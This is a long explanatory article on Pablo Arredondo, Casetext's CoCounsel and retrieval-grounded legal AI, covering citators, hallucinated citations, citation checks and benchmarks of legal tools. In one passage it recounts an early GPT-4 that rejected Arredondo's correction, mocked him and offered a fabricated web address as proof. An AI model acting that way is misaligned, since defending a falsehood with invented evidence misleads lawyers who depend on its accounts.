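# Pablo Arredondo on retrieval grounding and the design of trustworthy legal AI

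## Why Arredondo rejected the plain chatbot for legal work

Pablo Arredondo is a former patent litigator who builds research software for lawyers. In 2013 he co-founded Casetext, a legal research company. He helped create its legal assistant, CoCounsel, which Casetext launched in March 2023 on GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI. A large language model is trained on large amounts of text and answers by predicting one piece of text after another. Arredondo argues that lawyers can rely on such a model only as part of a larger system that looks up the law, shows its sources, is heavily tested and leaves the final judgment to a lawyer. He rejected the ungrounded chatbot, which answers from what its model learned in training without looking anything up.

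Stanford Law School's *A Discussion with Casetext Co-Founders Jake Heller, JD ’10, and Pablo Arredondo* recounts that Casetext began as Heller's idea for a free "Wikipedia for the law" written by practising lawyers. Lawyers who bill by the hour had little time to contribute, and the project failed. The company then took up Arredondo's idea for software that analyses a brief, the written argument a lawyer files with a court, and suggests cases its author has missed. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, bought Casetext in 2023 for $650 million in cash. Arredondo stayed until the end of 2025 and then, according to the trade news site LawNext, joined the legal software company Clio on 31 August 2026 to work on technology for courts. He has had a commercial interest in nearly every product he describes, which could bias his claims about how well they work.

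### What legal research has to deliver

American courts decide new disputes partly by following earlier decisions. A lawyer who cites a case to a judge therefore vouches that the case exists, that it says what the lawyer claims, and that it is still good law, meaning that no later court has taken away its authority. The last is the hardest to check by reading the case, because its text stays the same after another court overrules it. The overruling appears in a separate opinion, which the lawyer may never have seen.

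Simon Greenleaf found this out in front of a judge. In 1807 he was the only lawyer in the town of Gray, Maine, and in one of his cases he relied on an English decision that seemed to settle the matter. Another court had already overruled it, and the judge declared it "of no authority whatever", as Gallagher Law Library (2011) tells the story. Greenleaf began to collect such cases, and in 1821 he published the list as a book. Until then, the Library of Congress (2022) notes, American lawyers had no resource that kept track of how later courts treated a decision. (Arredondo likes to tell this story too, though he has placed it in the late 1800s.)

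Greenleaf's book was the first citator, a tool that shows how later courts have treated a case, including whether they overruled it. Starting in 1873, Frank Shepard sold the same kind of information on gummed slips that lawyers pasted into their law reports. Shepard's, the citator named after him, is now a LexisNexis product. Its main rival is KeyCite from Thomson Reuters.

Casetext needed its own citator once it decided to sell a full research service to lawyers who could not afford Westlaw. Human editors would make the final call on each case, but they could not read every opinion, so software had to pick out passages for them to review. In Cognitive Revolution's *AI and the Practice of Law*, a podcast interview from early 2024, Arredondo explained that a program searching for the word "overrule" misses passages where judges overrule a precedent in other words. His example was a judge who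 might "regretfully consign Jenkins to the dustbin of oblivion".

Legal search as a whole had the same weakness. Publishers began putting case law into computers around 1970, and lawyers could then search millions of opinions for a word, or for "patent" in the same sentence as "computer". Such a search returns irrelevant cases that happen to contain the word, which is a failure of precision, and misses relevant cases that use other words, which is a failure of recall. Arredondo considers the recall failure more insidious because a lawyer can discard an irrelevant result but has no way of noticing a case that never appeared.

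Citators were limited too, because they followed only direct citations. Arredondo compares them to a video-store clerk who, asked for something like *The Godfather*, offers only Part II and Part III. Casetext's brief analyser, CARA, tried to get round this by borrowing from music recommendations. Spotify suggests one song to listeners of another because the same people tend to play both, even though neither song mentions the other. CARA looked for similar patterns among the cases in a brief, but it still depended on citations and on the particular words its user had written.

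### Searching by meaning

In 2018 Google published a language model called BERT and released the code. BERT doesn't write answers but turns a passage into a long list of numbers, which training adjusts until passages with similar meanings have similar lists. A search engine can then compare the lists instead of the words. Casetext trained a version on American case law and applied it to the citator problem, and the system began to flag oddly phrased overrulings that the old method had missed. Arredondo calls this his first glimpse of what language models could do. He is careful about the word "understand", and says that BERT had probably just encoded language in a way that grouped such examples together.

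Casetext then used the same method to build a search engine called Parallel Search. Dewey B Strategic's *Bringing Neural Nets to the Law* prints its standard demonstration, in which the query was a full sentence saying that "McVader's termination of Skywalker for refusal to wear a mask" was not discriminatory. The engine returned cases about workers who had refused to wear hard hats, brazing goggles and cut-resistant gloves. A keyword search on the same sentence returned cases about "refusal", "mask" and "construed", but none matched the sentence's meaning. In another Casetext example, a sentence about unpaid Target employees waiting for "loss prevention inspections" returned an opinion about Apple workers and "exit searches".

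Vendors pick demonstrations that work, but LawNext's *New Casetext Product Lets You Use Its Powerful Search Tool* (2021) provides a little outside evidence. Its author, the legal journalist Bob Ambrogi, loaded several years of his own columns into a sister product and asked it questions he had chosen himself. When he asked about the greatest challenges facing the legal profession, it found a passage on courts overwhelmed by people without lawyers, even though the passage contained neither "challenges" nor "legal profession". Another question produced one irrelevant result among several good ones. This was a light test on a small collection.

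Parallel Search could rank a useless case first or overlook a vital one, but it could not return a nonexistent case because all its results came from a database of real opinions. Lawyers lost that protection when they moved from search models to models that generate text.

### How a model comes to invent a case

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far, then adds one of the likelier pieces and repeats. Those probabilities come from training, which stores patterns from the training text in the model's internal numbers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, an article from a Harvard law and technology journal, uses the engineers' term for this store, "parametric memory". The model has no list of cases to consult, and it doesn't compare its answer with a source unless somebody adds a step for that.

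This process makes legal citations easy to fabricate because they all follow one pattern: two party names, a volume number, an abbreviation for the series of reports, a page, a court and a year. The pattern appears so often in training data that a model can easily produce a correctly formatted citation. The prediction is usually correct for a famous case, whose names and numbers have appeared together many times, but an obscure case may have appeared so rarely that the model fills in names and numbers that merely fit the pattern. The result is a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact. The same process produces true answers, and the false ones read just as smoothly. Nick Hafen, who heads legal technology education at Brigham Young University's law school, called language models "prediction engines, not search engines" in ABA Journal's *Will generative AI ever fix its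 hallucination problem?*.

Errors are more likely when the question itself contains a false premise. The same article describes a user asking ChatGPT why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell*, the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage case. She had been in the majority, but ChatGPT's answer accepted the premise. This is a particular danger for lawyers, who often look for authority to support a conclusion they already hold.

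### The demonstration and the dead link

Casetext looked at an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-3, in 2020. Arredondo says the team was impressed but realized about ten minutes later that the model was too unreliable for lawyers. GPT-4 changed his mind. He and Heller saw it under a non-disclosure agreement on 16 September 2022, about ten weeks before ChatGPT's public release, and Casetext staff then got access through a Slack channel, as he told the podcast The Geek in Review. The company had been selling research tools for years, but it dropped its other plans almost at once. In the *Cognitive Revolution* interview, Arredondo first says the decision took 12 hours and later says 48.

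Arredondo was won over by the range of things GPT-4 could do with documents it was given. BERT could find a deposition, while GPT-4 could summarise it or turn disorganised files into a chronology. One company that tried CoCounsel before its launch asked whether it could read an expert witness's testimony from several past lawsuits and find contradictions for use in cross-examination. Arredondo often returns to this example, and in The Geek in Review he calls checking claims against evidence the heart of litigation. Fluent prose impressed him less, and he told ABA Journal (2023) that generating text was not what would matter most to the practice of law.

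During those first weeks he asked GPT-4 about a case he had litigated. The answer was wrong, but so believable that he began to doubt his memory. He typed back that it was mistaken and that he had argued the case. In MIT Technology Review's *AI might not steal your job, but it could change it* (2023), he called the model "a little sociopath" and recalled its reply. It said that he could "sit there and brag about the cases you worked on", but that it was right, and it offered as proof a web address that led nowhere.

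This is one man's recollection of an early version of GPT-4, and he has never presented it as a measurement. But he told it in much the same words a year apart, and Nathan Labenz, who interviewed him for *Cognitive Revolution* and also had early access, describes something very similar. Labenz asked GPT-4 whether his old chemistry professor had ever had a co-author called Labenz. It said yes and named a paper, and he had to check whether he had worked on it. Both men knew more about the subject than almost anyone and still wavered. A junior lawyer researching an unfamiliar field would have been much less able to challenge the answer. The dead link is the worse part of Arredondo's story because GPT-4 offered it as a way to check a fabrication, and the link was fabricated too.

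### Two objections and two kinds of error

Arredondo therefore argued against using GPT-4 as a chatbot for legal work because it hallucinates and is not up to date. Casetext's 2023 post *AI and machine learning experts, experienced attorneys, thousands of hours* gives the same two reasons and adds that OpenAI had warned users about relying on GPT-4 when the stakes were high.

A better model may hallucinate less, but it will still lack court decisions issued after its training ended. If one of those decisions overruled a case, the model will continue to treat that case as good law, the same mistake Greenleaf made. Many consumer chatbots can now search the web before they answer, so by 2026 the objection about outdated information applies more to using a model without search than to a fixed group of products.

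Ben Winters, who led work on AI and human rights at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, went further than Arredondo. He told MIT Technology Review that he would not trust the tool to keep important legal analysis current, and he called the culture of generative AI in law "overconfident, and unaccountable". Arredondo agrees that the model on its own can't be trusted to keep legal analysis current, but the two disagree about whether software and supervision around the model can make up for what it lacks.

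The answer depends on whether the error is an invented citation or a misread authority. An invented citation refers to a case or quotation that does not exist. Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, got three of these from Google's chatbot Bard and gave them to his own lawyer, who put them into a court filing without checking them. A misread authority is a real case cited for something it does not say or no longer supports. Jeffrey Ehrlich, a California appellate lawyer, ran into one when he tried CoCounsel for several months. He told ABA Journal that the tool never made up a case but did cite a state appeals court opinion without mentioning that the California Supreme Court had reversed it.

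A clerk or a simple program can catch an invented citation by looking it up, but to catch a misread case, somebody has to read the opinion, understand what it decided and know how later courts treated it. In the *Cognitive Revolution* interview, Arredondo calls made-up cases "cartoonish" and says his team worries more about a system that misreads a judge or misunderstands the user's question. Eugene Volokh, a law professor at UCLA who tracks AI errors in court filings, also warns of output that mischaracterises precedents or leaves out key context.

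In that interview and in Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), Arredondo sets out what a legal tool needs in addition to the model:

- retrieved law, so that the model answers from real and current documents
- sources that the lawyer can open and check
- testing of each task before release and after every change of model
- review by a lawyer, who remains responsible for the work

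## Answering from retrieved law and checking the citations

Engineers call the first item on Arredondo's list retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The system uses a search engine to find documents relevant to the question, then instructs the model to answer from them. Legal Current's *Podcast Highlights*, a Thomson Reuters page, quotes Arredondo describing this as anchoring the system in a search engine and making GPT-4 answer from "the real case law, not freestyling an answer".

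### How the early CoCounsel answered a question

Casetext had most of the search half in place before it saw GPT-4. Arredondo told Cognitive Revolution that the software first cut documents into passages. In a deposition transcript, a cut between a lawyer's question and the witness's answer can leave a passage that reads "No, never" without showing what the witness denied, so Casetext kept each question with its answer.

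The software then matched the passages to the user's question by meaning, using the same kind of vectors (lists of numbers) as Parallel Search. For case law, Casetext kept the system it had trained on US opinions, because it beat the alternatives the team tried in late 2022 and early 2023. Arredondo admitted that this was a long time ago in such a fast-moving field, and said he would switch as soon as something better came along.

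GPT-4 received the question, the retrieved passages and the instruction to rely on them. Casetext did not retrain GPT-4 for this. The passages and the instruction make a faithful answer much more likely but don't guarantee one.

Casetext added two checks for remaining errors, neither of which needs a language model. Each case in the answer had a link to the real opinion, and software searched that opinion for any words the answer quoted. LawNext's *Casetext Launches Co-Counsel, Its OpenAI-Based Legal Assistant* (2023) reported that users could also chat freely with GPT-4, but only after switching off "Safety Mode".

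### Why he preferred search to training

Law firms kept asking Arredondo for their own GPT-4, trained on decades of their briefs and memos. He told Cognitive Revolution that he had seen no evidence this would work better, and that the idea appealed mainly to the firms' egos. GPT-4 had already trained on so much text that a firm's files were "relatively paltry" by comparison. He advised letting GPT-4 search the files instead.

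He also rejected smaller models tuned for law. In April 2023 he told Stanford Law School that GPT-4 outperformed them, and he attributed its gains more to scale than to any legal training.

A third option was to skip the search and paste everything into the model. Models were accepting longer inputs, but they overlooked material in the middle. Arredondo compared them to a boat that supposedly seats 100 people but sinks with more than ten aboard.

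His advice to law firms has held up best. *NitiBench+* (2026) tests models on Thai law, including several that developers had trained further on Thai or legal text. Without a search tool, those models could produce little more of the law than the models they started from. One group of them cited the same provisions as the court on only 2 to 15 percent of the sub-questions. A search tool helped most models, but six did worse with one because they failed to use it. Thai law is based on statutes, so the result applies only loosely to American case law.

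Legal AI has become more capable. By August 2025, Arredondo was describing to The Geek in Review a system that takes in a whole litigation record, including depositions and expert reports, and maps out how to win the case without a trial. But American courts have issued millions of opinions, and a lawyer still needs a search engine to pick out the relevant ones.

His view of legal models needs more revision, because his old employer has since built a good one.

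### The model Thomson Reuters trained on its own content

On 24 August 2026 Thomson Reuters (2026) launched Thomson, a language model it had trained on material from Westlaw and its other services. The company started from Qwen3.5-397B, a model that anyone can download and modify. It spent about $40 million in all and used less than 10 percent of its content. The final training run cost under $450,000, according to the technical report *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026).

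In the company's tests, Thomson averaged 78.4 percent on legal tasks, compared with 73.3 for the model it started from and 78.3 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The gain was very uneven. Training raised the score from 70.6 to 85.7 on a benchmark of legal tasks for AI agents, but only from 87.3 to 88.9 on legal research, where every model had the same tools and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.8. Further training evidently made the model much better at legal work, but it added little to what a strong general model could already do with a good search tool.

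Thomson Reuters makes a stronger claim, that its training "produces gains that content access alone does not". One test it has publicised can't settle that. Hron and Schwarz (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model*, describe 53 research questions on which the company's model, Thomson, searched Westlaw and Practical Law, the company's library of legal guides, while its rivals searched the open web. Thomson won, but its access to those sources may explain the result.

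Other comparisons gave every model the same sources, and the choice of sources made more difference than the choice of model. A company scientist told SiliconANGLE that with Thomson Reuters content, Thomson did as well as the leading models or slightly better. *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance* reports that Thomson narrowly beat GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 with that content, but on the open web it trailed both by about 15 points on whether its sources backed its claims.

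Arredondo is therefore partly right. Thomson shows that a cheaper model trained on law can match the best general models, provided it starts from a strong general model. It doesn't replace retrieval, and Thomson Reuters doesn't use it that way. The company is first using it in CoCounsel to review large sets of documents, and CoCounsel uses other companies' models wherever they do better. Thomson Reuters has put a smaller version, *Thomson-1.0-Small*, online, where outsiders can test it.

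### Ten cases and ten working links

An invented example shows how much the two original checks can do. A woman slips on ice in her employer's car park before her shift, and her lawyer uses a research tool to find out whether she can claim workers' compensation. The tool produces a memo with the answer yes and citations to ten cases. All ten links open. The quote check flags one quotation that has "must recover" where the case has "may recover", and the lawyer corrects it.

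Two of the other nine cases don't support the memo. In one, the memo relies on a sentence where the judge summarizes the argument of the injured worker's lawyer just before rejecting it. In the other, the worker had already started her shift, so the question never came up. The search also failed to return a recent decision in which the state's highest court ruled against a worker hurt in the same way.

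The memo now passes both checks, but its conclusion is probably wrong. The quote check can't flag the rejected argument because the quoted words do appear in the opinion. Both checks cover only what the memo contains, so neither can detect the missing decision.

Arredondo told Cognitive Revolution that a case with a link "can't not be a real case", and in this example that is true ten times out of ten. Moments later he conceded that the tool sometimes misreads what a judge wrote. The two statements are consistent because the first means only that the case exists, not that the tool has described it correctly.

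At launch, Casetext had promised more, claiming that CoCounsel "does not make up facts, or 'hallucinate'" because it answered from reliable sources or not at all (quoted in Magesh, Surani et al., 2024, *Hallucination-Free?*). If hallucination means only citing a nonexistent case, the links come close to justifying that claim. But CoCounsel also makes up a fact about the law if its memo presents a losing argument as the court's ruling, and nothing in the design rules that out. By early 2024 Arredondo was speaking of "a de minimis amount of hallucination", which is easier to defend.

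### The Stanford test of 2024

Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested whether retrieval had solved the problem in products that lawyers could buy. They wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered the list in March 2024, before running the tests, so that nobody could accuse them of picking questions they already knew the tools got wrong. Some questions came from bar exam preparation. Others concerned overruled cases, disagreements between courts or simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

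The researchers graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, so the term covered misread cases as well as invented ones. They graded refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete.

| Tool, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
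| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | more than 1 in 6 |

According to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), GPT-4 without search hallucinated on 43 percent of the questions. So retrieval helped, but fell far short of what the vendors had advertised.

Many of the errors resemble those in the invented memo. Westlaw's tool said that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they made in the game *Second Life*. The opinion contains that phrase, but the judge was describing the defendant's announcement. Lexis+ AI presented a rule from a California case called *Arturo D.* as good law and cited a real case, *People v. Lopez*, that had overruled it.

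The researchers also traced the likely causes of the hallucinations, each of which could have more than one. Poor retrieval contributed to 47 percent of the hallucinations in Lexis+ AI but only 20 percent of those in Westlaw's tool, so a better search engine would have helped Westlaw less than Lexis. The most common cause in Westlaw's tool was faulty reasoning, often about relevant documents, which contributed to 61 percent of its hallucinations.

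Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the software wrote the sentence first, added citations afterwards and left out any case with a red KeyCite flag. If so, this safeguard left the overruled rule in the answer and removed the citation that could have warned the reader.

### What the vendors said

The study did not test Casetext's CoCounsel, so it can't show whether the launch claim was true of that product. But CoCounsel was more closely connected to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research than Thomson Reuters first suggested. In Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters* (2024), the company said that none of CoCounsel's technology was in AI-Assisted Research, then confirmed that innovations from Casetext had reached it through a shared platform. By then the company had stopped offering case law research under the CoCounsel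 name and was sending customers to the Westlaw tool.

The first version of the study, in May 2024, tested only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) pointed out that the researchers had quoted an executive's "nearly zero" claim about hallucinations without saying that he was talking about a different product. Thomson Reuters complained that they had tested the wrong tool. Stanford answered that the company had refused repeated requests for access to the right one, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). The company then gave the researchers access, and they found that this tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

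Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, replied for Thomson Reuters that the tool was about 90 percent accurate in internal tests on hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior one settled disagreements. Dahn thought the study had included kinds of questions that customers rarely ask. The company also uses "hallucination" only for fabrications, which it says it rarely sees.

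LexisNexis said its own data showed a much lower rate. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, the company promised "not perfection" but real linked citations, a promise the *Arturo D.* answer would satisfy.

Dahn's point about the questions is fair. Magesh and colleagues say they chose hard ones and were not estimating the error rate in everyday use, so a lawyer shouldn't read the table as the chance that the next answer is wrong. But the vendors' better figures came from tests they had not published, and Thomson Reuters conceded that all these models hallucinate even with retrieval. The study therefore refutes the claim that retrieval had eliminated hallucination in 2024, though its percentages describe products the vendors have since replaced.

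### Newer measurements

The problem continued after those products. In the 2026 decision *U.S. v. Farris*, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that the brief cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. One brief is not enough to estimate an error rate, but Casetext designed its quote check to stop false quotations, so either a check missed them or they entered the brief at a point where none ran.

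Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, measured how well models can catch such errors. They took excerpts from real appeal briefs, planted mistakes in them and added some machine-written descriptions of cases, 1,300 entries in all. OpenAI's GPT-5, working as an agent that could search legal databases and the web, caught these shares:

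- nonexistent cases: 100 percent
- citations that lead to a different case from the one named: 97.1 percent
- altered quotations: 82.6 percent
- real cases that do not support the point: 84 percent
- wrong page numbers: 18.2 percent, mainly because free databases often leave out the official page numbers

The fourth figure matters most here, because neither of Casetext's original checks could catch that error. If the agent had an 84 percent chance of catching each of the two bad cases in the car park memo, it would catch both about 71 percent of the time. That is a big improvement, but it would miss at least one in more than a quarter of such memos. The memo would also still lack the missing decision, since the test covers only citations already in the memo.

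The same researchers asked eight generations of free ChatGPT models to draft legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. GPT-5.1, from November 2025, invented 6.57 percent of its citations, significantly more than some earlier models. Newer models don't automatically fix the problem that made Arredondo turn to retrieval.

### Agents that plan, search and check themselves

The early CoCounsel searched, answered and stopped. Deep Research, which Thomson Reuters released in August 2025, uses a reasoning model, a language model that has learned by trial and error to work through a problem in steps. Joel Hron, the company's chief technology officer, explained in The Geek in Review that the agent writes a research plan, searches Westlaw, reads the cases and follows later decisions in KeyCite. If it finds nothing useful, it revises the plan. The user can see which cases it opens and why.

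Hron said the software looks up every case in the final report and adds a link only if it finds the case in Westlaw. The report also shows KeyCite's warning flags. Arredondo thinks the agent has an advantage over lawyers who stop reading at a red flag, because it can work out that a later court overruled only part of a case.

Deep Research also has a tool that checks whether a case supports what the answer claims. But the agent has to call that tool, and Hron said nothing guarantees it will do so in the right way at the right time. Some models in the Thai test had a search tool and never used it. Because the agent may not use the tool properly, and because the models work by probability, Hron would not promise that hallucinations will ever fall to zero.

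Arredondo thinks "hallucination" is the wrong word because it suggests that a working system has briefly malfunctioned. He borrowed a line from the comedian Chris Rock, "that tiger went tiger," to say that a model is working normally when it gets something wrong. Reasoning models, in his view, just get things wrong less often. If so, a model that checks citations can fail in the same way as the model that wrote them. Looking a case up in a database and matching a quotation letter by letter don't carry that risk, but neither method can establish what a judge meant.

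Thomson Reuters (2026) has since added a tool for the harder check to the version of CoCounsel it released on 20 August 2026. The tool, Deep Research Verify, examines whether a cited source supports a particular legal claim. It is meant to catch errors like the two bad cases in the car park memo.

Finding the missing decision requires better searching, where an agent has an advantage over the 2023 design. If the state's highest court cited any of the ten cases in that decision, KeyCite will list it, and an agent can find it by following the list. Otherwise, the agent has to come up with the right search on its own.

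## Testing the tool against expert work

Retrieval and citation checks reduce errors, but a company still has to find out how many remain before it sells the product. When Casetext rebuilt itself around GPT-4 in late 2022, it set up what Arredondo calls trust teams. He told Cognitive Revolution that their job was to try every day to find the software "messing up". They looked for invented cases, as well as ordinary wrong answers and quotations from the wrong case.

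### How Casetext decided what to release

The company built a set of tests that software could run repeatedly, and also had practising attorneys use the product, because Arredondo thinks automated tests can't replace them. When Casetext sold only a search engine, he disliked asking users for thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, which reminded him of a doctor who writes a prescription and then asks the patient how he did. He relented with GPT-4. CoCounsel users could report a bad answer immediately, staff called them to follow up, and the company held a weekly meeting only to deal with complaints.

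Casetext sold a CoCounsel "skill", its name for one defined task, only if the skill passed testing. Arredondo recalls about 16 skills in the beta version, perhaps more, and far fewer at launch. The launch version included legal research, contract analysis and deposition preparation, but not the timeline skill, which turned disorganized documents into a chronology. Beta users loved that skill and asked why Casetext had taken it away.

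A start-up loses something by withholding a popular feature, so this is decent evidence that the test results affected what was released. It is harder to tell how strict the tests were, because customers saw the list of skills on sale but not the scores behind it. Labenz, the interviewer, asked whether Arredondo tracked a particular number or had a threshold for reliability. He replied that nobody can promise error-free humans either, then described the links, the feedback button and the weekly meeting. He gave no pass mark or error rate for the timeline skill or any other.

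### Why a better model can make a worse product

OpenAI kept improving GPT-4, and Casetext kept its customers on the older version until it had tested the new one. Arredondo accepted the delay because a new model "might be better at one thing, but worse" at what lawyers use it for. An invented example shows the danger. Suppose a company has 100 tests, 60 on summarising documents and 40 on how later courts treated a case:

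| Tests passed | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries (60 tests) | 48 (80%) | 57 (95%) |
| Treatment of cases (40 tests) | 38 (95%) | 32 (80%) |
| Total (100 tests) | 86 | 89 |

A company that looked only at the total would switch to the new model. Its customers would get better summaries, but errors about whether a case is still good law would rise fourfold, from two to eight in the tests. Those errors are harder for a lawyer to spot than a bad summary. The company would do better to use the new model for summaries and keep the old one for case treatment. It should also read the failed answers before blaming the model, since luck can play a part in only 40 tests.

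A law firm's research tool can get much worse when its supplier switches to a newer model. *Legal Research Bench* (2026), from the AI testing company Vals AI, gives models a case law search, a web search and up to three hours for each question. Practising lawyers wrote the questions and listed the points a correct answer must contain, and an answer passes only if it has every one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 48.08 percent of the questions, while the newer GPT-6 Sol passed 28.85 percent and the later GPT-6.1 Sol passed 38.46 percent. GPT-6 Sol spent about 24 minutes per question, compared with 77 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and cost less than a quarter as much, so doing less work may explain some of the drop.

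Gains can be just as uneven. The legal AI company Legora found that GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, beat its predecessor by nearly 40 percent on a task involving financial statements but by only about 3 percent across all tasks, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

Rerunning every test after every update produces a lot of answers to grade, and one option is to have a model grade them. Labenz has GPT-4 rate video scripts from a weaker model, and he investigates if the average rating falls. Arredondo was warier because Casetext had no stronger model to grade GPT-4's answers. "It's not like we have GPT-5 to go police GPT-4," he said. As with citation checks, a model that grades an answer may make the same mistake as the model that wrote it. Arredondo had seen GPT-4 improve its own work in document review, where a second pass ranked the most important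 documents better than the first. He expected some experiments with grading but would not hand quality control over to GPT-4.

The worry is smaller when a human supplies the right answer. Vals AI also often uses models as graders, but for its first report on legal products it gave the grading model a reference answer and asked about one required point at a time. The grader then only had to compare two texts, which is much easier than working out the law.

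### The bar exam and the law librarians

Arredondo helped run the best-known test of GPT-4's legal ability. In 2023 he and three colleagues, Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Shang Gao, gave the model all three parts of the Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use to license lawyers. The parts are multiple-choice questions, essays and practical drafting tasks. GPT-4 scored about 297 out of 400, enough to pass in every state that uses the exam.

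OpenAI advertised that GPT-4 had scored around the top 10 percent of test takers on the bar exam. Eric Martínez, in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), traced that percentile to figures from February sittings, when many candidates have failed the previous July. He put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates and, among people who passed, at about the 48th overall and the 15th on the essays. He reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how the team had graded the written parts. GPT-4 probably still passed the exam, but the claim that it scored in the top 10 percent does not hold.

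Arredondo himself never relied much on the paper. A year after CoCounsel's launch, he told The Geek in Review that it was a "cool milestone" and "kind of marketing". He was convinced by law librarians, who evaluate research tools for a living and, in his experience, love to tear them apart. They tried CoCounsel's legal research and called it "solid", which he says is the highest praise he has heard from a law librarian.

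Arredondo has a point about the exam. It tested GPT-4 alone, on questions with settled answers, whereas a lawyer's research starts with finding out which law applies. The librarians tried the whole product on the job it was built for. But the only account of their verdict comes from Arredondo, who was selling the product, and it omits their names, their questions and any count of errors. An expert who tries a few dozen searches can also be impressed by a tool that is wrong one time in ten.

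### Two yardsticks

By August 2025 Arredondo wanted a firmer test. He complained on The Geek in Review that legal AI companies mostly measured themselves against one another. He said two other comparisons deserved more attention: "Where are humans" and where is "Anthropic out of the box", meaning a general model that anyone can buy, used without customization.

The human baseline matters because lawyers also make mistakes, and a 10 percent error rate might be unacceptable or an improvement depending on how often they do. The general-model baseline lets buyers see what the specialist product adds. That comparison is awkward for a vendor because of the price difference. In early 2024 CoCounsel cost around $200 per lawyer per month, roughly ten times a ChatGPT subscription.

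Vals AI's *Industry Reports*, published in February 2025, had already provided an outside test of legal AI tools against lawyers' work. Large law firms supplied more than 500 sample questions and model answers across seven tasks, and some of the documents ran to hundreds of pages. A staffing company hired ordinary lawyers to do the same work in two weeks without AI. The lawyers didn't know they were part of a study. Four vendors took part and chose which tasks to enter.

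| Task | Lawyers | CoCounsel | Best AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | 71.1% | 73.2% | 75.1% (Harvey) |
| Questions about documents | 70.1% | 89.6% | 94.8% (Harvey) |
| Summaries | 50.3% | 77.2% | 77.2% (CoCounsel) |
| Chronologies | 80.2% | 78.0% | 80.2% (Harvey) |
| Transcript analysis | 53.7% | not entered | 77.8% (Harvey) |
| Contract redlining | 79.7% | not entered | 65.0% (Harvey) |
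| Research in company filings | 70.1% | not entered | 55.2% (Oliver) |

The tools did best where the answer lay in a document they had been given. Lawyers did better at marking up contracts and at searching company filings, which takes several steps. Casetext had withheld its timeline skill two years earlier, but by 2025 CoCounsel could produce chronologies about as well as the lawyers, with a difference smaller than the margin of error.

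CoCounsel beat the lawyers by more than ten points on average across its four tasks, 79.5 to 67.9. Thomson Reuters' *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work* incorrectly tells customers that it did so on each task. It led by two points on data extraction and trailed by two on chronologies.

Vals AI's second report, *VLAIR* (2025), added a general model and case law research, neither of which the February report had included. It put 200 research questions from law firms to three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), to ChatGPT with web search, and to lawyers who could use anything except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy counted for 50 percent of the score, the quality of the sources for 40 percent and presentation for 10 percent.

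The AI products scored between 74 and 78 percent overall, while the lawyers scored 69 percent. ChatGPT and the legal products both scored 80 percent on accuracy, but the legal products averaged six points higher on their sources.

The lawyers scored lower overall, but they did better than the AI products on four of the ten types of question, including ones that called for judgment or context, and got fewer zeros. Vals AI thinks they lost marks partly because their shorter answers left out points on the law firms' lists. A client might prefer short answers that are right to long ones that are sometimes worthless, but the two can get similar average scores.

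The benchmark made both of the comparisons Arredondo wanted, but not for his own product. Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in and gave no reason. The legal publisher vLex entered its assistant, Vincent, but withdrew it before publication. Clio, where Arredondo now works, sells Vincent. Vals AI collected the answers in July 2025, so when Arredondo called for these comparisons in August, his employer at the time, Thomson Reuters, had already missed the chance to take part in this one. Vals AI lets every vendor withdraw before publication, and at least one participant is its customer. It can't get the products without the vendors' consent, but the published scores probably make the market look better than it is.

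In a newer Stanford comparison of AI with human experts, sixteen law professors wrote answers to 40 contract law questions, then judged a mix of their colleagues' answers and AI answers without knowing which was which. Toohey (2026), in *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*, reports that the AI answers won three-quarters of nearly 3,000 comparisons. This is a striking result for explaining settled law to students, but much weaker evidence that AI can find the one recent decision that changes the answer for a client.

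Even the best models often fail at that harder work. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the Vals AI research ranking in November 2026 with 55.77 percent. The marking is strict, and an answer with nine of ten required points fails. Vals AI defends this by arguing that a nearly complete answer can be more dangerous than a plainly wrong one. All the models did worse when they had to reconcile conflicting authorities. Questions about whether a rule was still good law were only slightly harder than average. The ranking covers 91 models but no lawyers, so it doesn't show whether a junior associate would score higher than 55.77 percent.

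### What is left of the contrast with chatbots

Looking things up no longer sets a legal tool apart, because chatbots now search the web. In the Vals AI test, ChatGPT gave better sources than the legal products on questions that needed the latest information. The legal products often search only their own databases.

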